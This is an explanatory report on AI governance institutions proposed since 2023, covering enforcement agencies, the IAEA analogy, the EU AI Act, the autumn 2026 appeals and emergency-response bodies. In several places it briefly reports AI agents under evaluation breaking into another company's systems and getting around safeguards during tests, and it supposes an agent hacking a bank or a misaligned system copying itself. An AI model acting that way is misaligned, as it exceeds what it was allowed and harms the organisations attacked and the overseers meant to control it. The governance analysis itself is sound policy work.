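# Predicted international AI institutions that did not materialize after 2023

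## What was proposed before 2024 and how to tell whether it exists

During 2023, scholars, officials and AI companies proposed dozens of new international institutions to govern artificial intelligence (AI). Some of what they proposed now exists. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a yearly forum for governments, and national testing institutes have formed a network. But as of December 2026, no body fully does any of four jobs the proposals described: licensing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) or enforcing limits on it, coordinating the response to international emergencies caused by AI, building frontier AI jointly for several states, and sharing AI's benefits among countries.

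*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of the proposals of the period, uses the term "international institution" broadly. The term covers formal organizations with a founding treaty, such as the World Health Organization, but also small secretariats that help states carry out a single treaty, and informal groups of governments such as the G7 and G20. A call for "an international institution for AI" could therefore mean anything from an inspectorate with legal powers to a regular meeting of ministers.

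### Why AI prompted the calls

In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, and within months others had proposed models from climate science and civil aviation, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts.

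*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), by eleven authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, made the fullest early case for acting internationally. It argued that national regulation might not manage the risks of AI even at home, because people can use a model across borders and the damage from misuse or accidents crosses them too. It also argued that governments expect strategic gains from AI, which gives each a reason to regulate less than its rivals do.

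The other arguments were about access to AI's benefits. Many societies lack the computing power, internet access or trained people to use advanced AI, and private developers may not design or price their products with those societies in mind. Developers may also hold back exports to countries whose rules are inconsistent or inadequate, so common standards could widen access as well as reduce risk.

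### Two ways of sorting the proposals

Ho and colleagues listed eight tasks, then asked what sort of organization might perform them. Four concern research and the spread of technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as data, models and computing power ("compute"). Monitoring includes audits, certificates and licences.

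The paper also noted which tasks some international effort already covered in mid-2023. The OECD, the G7 and others were working on consensus, the standards organizations ISO and IEC had begun work on norms, and a few governments had imposed export controls on chips. The paper listed no existing effort for safety research, frontier development, access or compliance monitoring. Bodies for three of those four tasks are still missing or incomplete.

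To fill the gaps they sketched four institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would produce expert assessments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, run as a public-private partnership, would acquire or develop advanced systems and make them available to countries that lack them.
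- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers compute and access to companies' models for safety work. Its precedents include CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory that its member states fund and run together.

Maas and Villalobos instead reviewed the literature. The first version of their review covered 47 proposals for new AI institutions and the later version 49, along with 35 commonly cited precedents from other fields and 24 they considered neglected. They sorted these by function into seven models. The table lists their models alongside the institutions of Ho and colleagues and shows where the four missing bodies belong.

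| Model in Maas and Villalobos | Nearest institution in Ho and colleagues | Missing body |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Commission on Frontier AI | None |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | No separate institution; the Advanced AI Governance Organization would set norms | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Advanced AI Governance Organization (standards, help with applying them) | None |
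| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Advanced AI Governance Organization (compliance monitoring, control of inputs) | Enforcement agency |
| Stabilization and emergency response | No counterpart | Emergency-response body |
| International joint research | AI Safety Project for safety research; Frontier AI Collaborative for building frontier AI | Joint frontier project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Benefit-distribution organization |

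The fit is imperfect, and two rows need care. Ho and colleagues include no emergency body. Maas and Villalobos found relatively few proposals for one, but called enforcement proposals "particularly widespread and prevalent". The lack of an emergency body is more a gap in governance than a failed prediction, because few people had predicted or even requested one.

Joint research is also hard to assess, because the category covers very different proposals. The AI Safety Project would study companies' models under agreements with those companies. It would not have to train a frontier model of its own, so even a large shared safety laboratory would not count as a joint frontier project. Some of the proposals that Maas and Villalobos put in this category would give one international project a monopoly on the most advanced AI and ban everyone else from developing it, which would also require an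 enforcement agency.

### Doubts the authors already had

None of these authors wrote as if new institutions were on their way. Ho and colleagues doubted that an international organization could set standards fast enough to keep up with AI, and they were unsure what would get states to join. They worried that a body distributing powerful general-purpose systems would also spread dangerous ones, and that companies would not give a safety project adequate access to their models. Ho's summary for Google DeepMind, *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (2023), also listed the public sector's limited capacity on frontier AI as an obstacle.

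In 2023, Maas and Villalobos had doubts about building new institutions, which was only one of the options they described. Governments could also regulate at home and let the effects spill over abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or adapt existing organizations. They warned that proposals modeled on decades-old organizations "may often underestimate" how much global governance has changed since. They said states had come to prefer extending old norms and adapting old bodies, the United States was moving from treaties towards nonbinding agreements, and by some measures international organizations were becoming less central to world politics. People now offer several of the same reasons for why the predicted institutions did not materialize.

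Their conclusion says that most of the proposals were vague about the attributes an institution would need in order to work. The proposals left open whether a body should combine several functions as the IAEA does, whether it should be a formal organization or a club, whether it should decide by consensus or by majority, and how it would update its mandate as the technology changed. This makes it hard to tell whether a given proposal has been realized. If the proposer never specified the agency's powers, almost any new AI office could be counted as fulfilling the proposal.

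### Proposals, expectations and forecasts

Someone who proposes an agency is saying that governments should create it, and may think they are unlikely to do so, so the 49 proposals should not be counted as predictions. Even the OpenAI founders wrote only that the world would probably need an IAEA-like body eventually, without predicting that governments would create one.

An expectation goes further and says that something will happen, though usually without a number or a date. There are fewer of these. Maas and Villalobos thought the climate of attention in 2023 seemed "potentially more supportive" of landmark institutions than in earlier years. This is about as close as they came to predicting one. The Carnegie Endowment paper, published in March 2024, is a clearer case. It said that the search for a single institutional solution had faded and that the world would likely see several overlapping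 institutions instead. That expectation has held up well so far.

Forecasts attach a probability to a defined event with a deadline, so that anyone can score them afterwards. Most of the public ones on this subject come from Metaculus, a site where volunteers estimate the chances of future events and the site combines their answers. The question closest to the OpenAI idea is Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023), which opened on 8 October 2023 and concerns an agency to oversee "transformative" AI before 2030. In early 2025 its 69 forecasters stood at 50%, with a range of 20% to 65%. By June 2026 there were 87 forecasters and the figure was 47%, which appeared beside a related question, Metaculus' *Will the Global Partnership on AI be active by the following years?*. (On that one, 14 forecasters gave the partnership, an existing forum, a 33% chance of still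 being active in 2031.)

A looser question, Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, requires participation from at least three G7 countries. The table gives these figures and a few others.

| Event | Deadline | Probability | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-like agency for transformative AI | Before 2030 | 47% | June 2026 |
| New AI safety organization with at least three G7 members | Before 2029 | 49% (35% at another, undated reading) | June 2026 |
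| Mechanism to distribute the benefits of AI | Before 2030 | 3% | June 2026 |
| US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | Before 2030 | 26% | August 2025 |
| US and China are party to such a treaty | 2030 | 16% | August 2025 |
| US and China sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence | Before 2030 | 5% | June 2026 |

Forecasters thus gave an oversight agency roughly even odds and a benefits mechanism almost none. The crowds were small, so their forecasts are imprecise, but a gap of more than forty points is hard to attribute to noise. An earlier forecast for a treaty was also low. At a workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute in spring 2023, the median forecast was a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. Only five or six people, on average,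 answered each question.

Forecasts vary considerably with the wording of the question. The two treaty forecasts that Metaculus users made in August 2025 differ by ten percentage points, mainly because one requires the two countries only to sign the treaty and the other requires them to be party to it. A small play-money market, *Will a international AI watchdog body enter into force*, stood at 64% in December 2025 for a body modelled on the IAEA by 30 May 2027. The Metaculus forecast for an agency was lower, even though it allowed two and a half more years. But the market's rules don't require the United States or China to be members, so a treaty among countries with no frontier developers could resolve it as yes.

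None of the forecasts in the table has reached its deadline, so nobody can yet say they were wrong. An older question on a related subject has closed. *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020) asked whether a major company would commit by 2025 to share extraordinary profits from AI. Forecasters gave this a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

### What exists now

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members write reports that may inform policy but not prescribe it. In September 2026 they published their first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The Assembly also created the Global Dialogue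 on AI Governance, a forum that first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027 (Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). National AI safety institutes, which are government teams that test models, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as it has been called since December 2025. The OECD collects voluntary reports from AI developers on how they follow the G7's 2023 code of conduct. The newest institution is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

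Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, this has advantages for AI because governments can choose different members for different problems and make progress through nonbinding agreements while treaties remain out of reach. It also has drawbacks. Nobody has the authority to assign neglected work, so bodies may duplicate each other's efforts while something important goes undone. For example, five bodies might all discuss AI without any of them being able to inspect a data centre. A government that dislikes one forum can also turn to another or set up a rival.

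### The test

Since the proposals were vague and the existing bodies overlap, a count of new organizations says little. A better test starts from the job. A model counts as filled when some body meets all of these conditions:

1. It has a mandate for the job, in a founding text or a later decision by its members.
2. Its members include the states that host frontier developers, which in late 2026 means above all the United States and China.
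3. It has the powers that the job requires.
4. It has a budget and staff.
5. It has begun the work.

If only some of these hold, the model counts as partly filled. An existing organization that acquired the right mandate and powers would count as fully as a new one, since Ho and colleagues allowed that existing institutions might take on the roles they described.

Which powers are adequate depends on the type of institution. An enforcement agency must be able to check compliance with binding rules and impose or trigger consequences. An emergency body must at least be able to receive warnings and coordinate government responses. A joint project needs enough compute and staff to train frontier models, and a benefit-distribution organization needs money, compute, training or model access to distribute. Where a proposer did not specify powers, the standard has to be what the job requires.

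The membership condition is the most open to dispute. It is hard to avoid for an enforcement agency, which would have very little to inspect if none of its members hosted frontier developers. Ho and colleagues thought it particularly important that governance cover the countries whose firms are on the frontier. They also noted that a small club of like-minded states can decide faster, though starting small makes it harder to enlist others later. The condition is weakest for a joint frontier project. A group of middle powers could in principle pool its money and train a frontier model without the United States or China, and it would be odd to call that project a failure when it would still meet the other four conditions.

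The UN panel is a useful test case because it belongs to none of the four missing models. It does well as a body for scientific consensus. It has a mandate from an Assembly that includes both the United States and China, it can publish its findings without UN approval, it has a secretariat, and it has started work. It is debatable whether a secretariat that draws on several UN offices amounts to a budget of its own. If judged as an enforcement agency, the panel would fail on mandate and powers, because its reports may not prescribe policy and it has no authority to inspect anyone.

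## An international agency to license AI or enforce limits on it

Under most proposals for an enforcement agency, a developer that crosses a threshold would register its plans with an authority, let inspectors or auditors check its work, and face consequences if they find a violation. The proposals differ on who would carry out each step, and above all on whether an international body would deal with companies directly or only with their governments.

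### From threshold to consequence

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out a detailed plan for national regulators, followed by an international agency that would harmonize their rules and check that countries apply them.

The threshold determines which developers the rules cover. Regulators care about what a model can do, but developers often learn this only after training it. Most proposals therefore measure compute, usually as the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Belfield set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above the same figure to the US government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold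 and below the American one.

A fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's capability over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. Part of the saving comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations, so a model as capable as one the agency used to inspect can fall below the threshold. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise over time so that it would catch only a few frontier systems. This would keep the burden on industry small, but more models as capable as earlier frontier systems would go uninspected.

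Registration would begin with a company telling its government about a large training run before starting it. Later the regulator could demand a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators submit. Both steps are forms of reporting. In time they could become licensing, in which the company would need the regulator's approval to start the run, as it would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments, and a second approval to release the model.

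The easiest inspections need only documents. An auditor can check whether a company has published the safety policy it promised and whether its security meets that policy's requirements. Data centres could also file anonymized usage reports. One proposal is to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that fails to respond in time might be in use for an unreported training run. Inspectors would visit data centres last. It is still uncertain whether such methods would catch someone determined to cheat.

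Someone then has to rule on the inspectors' findings, and this step is more political than technical. Inspectors can report that a data centre's chips were busy when its operator said they were idle, but governments tend to decide for themselves whether this counts as a violation.

A national regulator could respond to a violation by halting the training run, penalizing the developer or stopping it from buying more chips. An international agency has no police and cannot do any of this on a member country's territory without that country's help. The more developed proposals therefore rely on trade for enforcement.

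### Four designs

The OpenAI founders described their international agency only briefly in May 2023. It could inspect any project above some threshold of capability or compute, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits. The founders wanted the agency to deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. Companies could begin following its requirements voluntarily, and countries could then adopt them one by one. The founders did not explain what would happen to a country that refused.

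Guterres said in June 2023 that he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. A month later he told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity, and he named three possible models: the IAEA, which carries out inspections; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards and audits how countries apply them; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. His support therefore left open whether the new body would carry out inspections.

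Ho and colleagues were more cautious about enforcement. Checking compliance was only a possible later task for their Advanced AI Governance Organization, which might do it alone or with industry groups. They expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, although they thought the great powers might share an interest in safe systems.

In August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions and leave the regulation of companies to national regulators. It would examine whether a jurisdiction's laws and regulators met international standards for civilian AI. Member states would ban imports of goods made with AI from countries that lacked a certificate, and could also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialized chips, to those countries. Certification could require a country to apply these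 trade measures, which would discourage members from trading with outsiders.

The model has working precedents in finance and aviation. The Financial Action Task Force reviews countries' rules against money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. It cannot punish them, but banks become warier of dealing with a listed country, so governments work hard to get off the list. In aviation, the United States assesses whether other countries meet international standards for overseeing their airlines, and it can limit flights by airlines from countries that do not.

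Belfield's International AI Agency would look at companies and their data centres, and might eventually send its own inspectors. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology and share its benefits while guarding against misuse. Members of a separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that fell short of the agency's standards. Belfield compares this rule to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without IAEA safeguards.

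The agreement would grow out of existing export controls. It would begin with a registry of advanced chips, which could rely on reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, then security features built into the chips, and finally a ban on sales to countries outside the agency. New chips outclass old ones within a few years, so a country could not get around the ban for long by stockpiling. A country that came back into compliance could buy again. Belfield and colleagues estimated that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so ordinary trade would continue.

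| Proposal | Whom the agency would check | What it could do | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI founders | Projects above a capability or compute threshold | Inspect, require audits, limit deployment | None described |
| Ho and colleagues | Left open | Set standards; possibly audit and issue certificates or licences | Left open; access to AI might reward joining |
| Trager and colleagues | National laws and regulators | Certify jurisdictions | Import bans and export controls |
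| Belfield | Companies and data centres | Set standards, monitor remotely, possibly inspect | No large purchases of advanced chips |

Certifying jurisdictions is less intrusive for governments, because no foreign inspector has to enter a data centre, but it depends entirely on national regulators. A country could pass exemplary laws, earn its certificate and then ignore violations by its leading company. Checking projects directly would reveal more, but it would also expose trade and military secrets to outsiders. Belfield recalls that American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. He also points out that an agency could combine the two approaches by certifying countries and spot-checking a few sites.

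Both trade threats would work better against some countries than others. Refusing to sell chips would put heavy pressure on a country that imports them, but very little on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones. An import ban could hurt a large exporter, but it would also hurt the countries imposing it.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

The IAEA has less power than the name "IAEA for AI" suggests. Its inspections are a form of accounting. A country without nuclear weapons that has joined the NPT declares its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors measure the material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the declaration. If the figures do not match and the country cannot explain why, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can find it in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council.

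Beyond reporting a violation to the UN Security Council, the International Atomic Energy Agency can do little more than cut off technical assistance and suspend a member's privileges. It cannot fine anyone, shut down a plant or impose economic sanctions. North Korea is the standard example. In 1993 it refused to let inspectors into two suspected nuclear waste sites, and the agency's Board reported it to the Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The inspectors had noticed the discrepancy early, but North Korea did not fear the consequences enough to be deterred.

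National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors. An international body that approved AI training runs would therefore go beyond what the IAEA has ever done for nuclear power.

A more serious problem for the analogy is how the NPT treats the great powers. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would apply its weakest inspections to the two countries with the most frontier developers, and would spend its time on countries with little or no frontier AI to inspect.

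### Where the analogy holds

Belfield answered three common criticisms of the comparison. One was that AI is intangible software. Belfield replied that training a model is a physical process, even if the finished model is not, and wrote that if compute kept growing as it had, the largest training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips, which would be hard to hide. The suppliers are also easier to monitor than those in the nuclear trade. Many steps in making advanced AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each nuclear-related good under international export controls has between 6 and 59.

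This is a good argument for monitoring training, but it doesn't apply once training ends. Unlike enriched uranium, a trained model is a file that a thief or the developer can copy with almost no effort. Belfield accepted this, which is why the proposed controls concentrate on the period before and during training. The scheme also assumes that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute in a few big data centres. Belfield conceded that it would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

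Other critics said that states do not agree about AI's dangers as they did about nuclear ones when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield expected government testing of new models to supply evidence of the dangers. Governments have since moved closer to agreement. In September 2026, more than 20 leaders declared that frontier models pose serious risks if poorly managed, citing AI systems that had got around safeguards during tests and broken into real systems. But they had not agreed on an agency, so a lack of shared concern can only partly explain why none exists.

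The last criticism was that the IAEA is itself a failure. Belfield replied that most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations. North Korea supports both views, since the IAEA detected its violations but enforcement failed.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons for AI in nuclear history. It finds that critics of the analogy also point to AI's many civilian uses, the leading role of private companies, and its fast and unpredictable development. But many authors don't assume that the two technologies are alike, and use the analogy to find out which policies would fail for AI or to win consideration for ideas that would otherwise sound extreme.

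These authors most pointedly cite the Baruch Plan as a cautionary case. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is among the 43, argue that it did so because the plan looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance. They say the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

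A similar objection applies to Belfield's scheme. Belfield thought the most likely outcome was an agency of US allies, without China, that offered access to chips as the reward for joining. China would have good reason to see this as a renamed version of the export controls it already opposes. Belfield answers that, unlike the controls of the time, the agreement would at least let a country buy chips if it could prove its compliance.

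### What states chose in 2024

Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, and it published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its members discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend creating one. They wrote that states might need a stronger institution with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. They did not say how serious or concentrated the risks would have to be, so governments can always argue that such an institution is not yet needed.

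The body instead recommended seven lighter arrangements: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. Days later, the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a nonbinding agreement to set up the panel and the dialogue, neither of which has enforcement powers.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the levels of risk that would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals before the next summit in Paris. Agreed levels could have served as the threshold that every enforcement proposal needs. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations for Paris, called for a World AI Organization that would define binding standards and how compliance would be audited.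 The Paris summit in February 2025 produced neither the thresholds nor the organization.

### The European Union's powers

The EU has set up most of the sequence for its own market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

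The Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself, including by accessing their source code. If it finds a problem, it can order the provider to fix it, restrict the model's availability or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

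All this applies to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in the EU, whether or not their governments approve. Maas and Villalobos had listed this kind of spillover from domestic regulation as an alternative to new institutions.

The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission but not to get its permission to train or release a model, so it is not a licensing system. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules for general-purpose models mainly apply to models on the EU market, and lawyers dispute how far they cover systems that a company uses only internally. A developer could keep its most capable model out of Europe and still use it elsewhere. The Commission can threaten to bar a company from a large market, but it cannot inspect a data centre in the United States on its own authority.

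### The appeals of autumn 2026

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. In the official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, "enable verification", and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. They do not say that it should belong to the UN. Some reports made the appeal sound firmer than it was. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), for example, described the leaders as seeking a "UN-backed body".

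Reports also differ on how many countries joined. The appeal launched with 22 signatories, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and both the president and the prime minister of Finland. That leaves 20 countries, which matches the count in the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave the number as 21 countries plus the Commission. The extra country could come from counting Finland twice or from a late signature, since the appeal stayed open to other leaders.

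Which countries did not sign matters more than the exact number that did. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates' signature is of some interest because Belfield had named the country as a chip importer that might resent a licensing scheme with export limits, but the appeal mentions no such limits.

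The signatories also asked for less than most of the 2023 proposals. An institution could enable verification without carrying it out, or convene states when a threshold is crossed without having the power to stop anything. The appeal calls for mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks, but it addresses that demand to companies and names no authority to enforce it.

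France took a different route with President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which began with six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. That commitment does not include an international inspectorate. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters needing immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

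Two weeks later, when the Paris Call had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. Trager and colleagues proposed similar trade measures, but theirs would exclude goods from uncertified countries rather than companies that refuse the principles.

Macron made the argument in a video message to a summit co-hosted by the UN in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026. Guterres asked member states at the summit for a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's news service, lists what the framework would contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support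 for countries that need help applying these measures.

The timetable is unclear. allAfrica reports that Guterres called on states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place. Both accounts can be true if talks start now and end in late 2027, but a year is short for negotiations that have not begun. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the request. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that one candidate for the post made that call in September.

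The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that Guterres suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He did not ask for an agency this time, and none of the reported elements is a licence or a penalty. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She wanted that power written into the terms of sale, which would give a small country some means of enforcement without waiting for an international body.

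### Applying the test

The table sets the five conditions against the one working regime and the two main requests of autumn 2026.

| Condition | European Commission under the AI Act | Institution in the Call for Control | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Yes, for the EU market | None yet | None yet |
| United States and China as members | No, though the rules cover their companies' sales in the EU | Neither signed the appeal | Open to both as UN members |
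| Powers | Evaluations, orders, withdrawals and fines; no licensing | Proposed: standards, help with verification, convening states | Proposed: independent evaluation and oversight |
| Budget and staff | Yes | None | None |
| Work begun | Enforcement powers in force since August 2026 | No | No |

The Commission comes closest by a wide margin. It acts for 27 countries under binding law and can impose real penalties, which is more than the IAEA can do. By this test, an enforcement agency partly exists, at a regional level, and a licensing agency does not exist at all. The Commission fails the membership condition, and its reach over foreign companies only partly makes up for this. It has the most influence when a company wants to sell a model in Europe and the least while the model is still being trained abroad, which is when Belfield and the OpenAI founders most wanted an authority to step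 in.

A club of US allies would do better on that point, because it would include the United States, which has the most frontier developers, and could control the supply of chips. Without China, it would still not meet the membership condition. The UN framework is the only one of the three open to both countries from the start, and its content is the least settled.

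## An international body for AI emergencies

An emergency-response body would make sure that, when enforcement fails to stop dangerous AI from doing harm, the affected governments hear quickly and can respond together. Governments have not created one, although it would need much less power than an agency that inspects data centres and so might have been expected first. The United States and China came closest in September 2026, when they promised to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

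### The model and its few proposals

*International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos's review of proposals, lists three jobs for bodies of this type: looking for weaknesses that could turn an accident into a wider crisis, warning of emergencies and coordinating the response, and making states' behaviour predictable enough that nobody starts a war by mistake.

One precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and regulators, and mostly does the first job. Another is the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, which deals with natural disasters. Interpol's "red notices" alert police forces to wanted people, and one author suggested similar alerts about dangerous AI systems. Maas and Villalobos added two precedents that they thought others had overlooked: the World Health Organization's (WHO) procedure for declaring an international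 health emergency, and the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

They describe only two AI proposals under this heading, and neither is mainly an alarm system. Pauwels's Global Foresight Observatory would help governments prepare for the effects of new technology. Bremmer and Suleyman's Geotechnology Stability Board would be closer to a regulator. It would coordinate national regulators, stop companies from seeking out lenient countries, and perhaps block uploads of highly dangerous open-source models.

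But several proposals that the review puts in other categories include emergency work. Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency, classed as an enforcement proposal, would give early notice of emergencies and trace who was responsible for a "rogue" system. Mulgan and colleagues wanted a global incident database as part of a scientific observatory. Scharre, Horowitz, Khan and others proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent. Interest in emergency work therefore went beyond the two proposals counted, but most people imagined it as part of a larger body, and governments did not create those larger bodies.

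The review's one objection to the whole model is that international coordination may be far too slow to counter a misaligned AI system that has already been deployed. Slowness is a serious problem when a system copies itself faster than officials can coordinate. It matters less for an ordinary break-in, where a victim warned within a day can still change passwords and disconnect machines.

### How the nuclear and health systems work

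Both older systems took their present form because a government was slow to report an emergency. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet Union admitted it only two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September. The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on disease outbreaks, are older, but WHO members rewrote them in 2005 after China had been slow to report SARS.

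An emergency body first has to learn that an emergency has happened. Radiation crosses borders, so neighbours can discover an accident that a government is hiding. Under the health regulations, each country must run its own surveillance, but the WHO can also act on news reports and ask the government to confirm them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. The WHO learned of COVID-19 this way, when its China office noticed a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission. A break-in by an AI agent is harder to spot from outside, because the evidence is in the logs of the company that runs the agent and those of the victim, who may not realize that the intruder was an AI.

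Next comes the duty to notify. Under the nuclear convention, a state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and any country that may be physically affected if an accident could send a significant release of radiation across a border. The duty does not extend to accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report voluntarily. The health regulations are more precise. A government has 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to report it if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

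1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A common severity scale helps everyone quickly understand how serious an emergency is. The nuclear scale has seven levels, each roughly ten times more severe than the one below. Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 7 a month later. It helps that the convention's duty to notify does not depend on the rating. The OECD has published definitions that separate AI incidents from hazards and serious incidents from disasters, but they do not require anyone to report anything.

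An emergency system also needs contact points that can be reached around the clock. The nuclear convention requires the IAEA and every member state to have one, and the health regulations require much the same. This part of the system probably costs the least.

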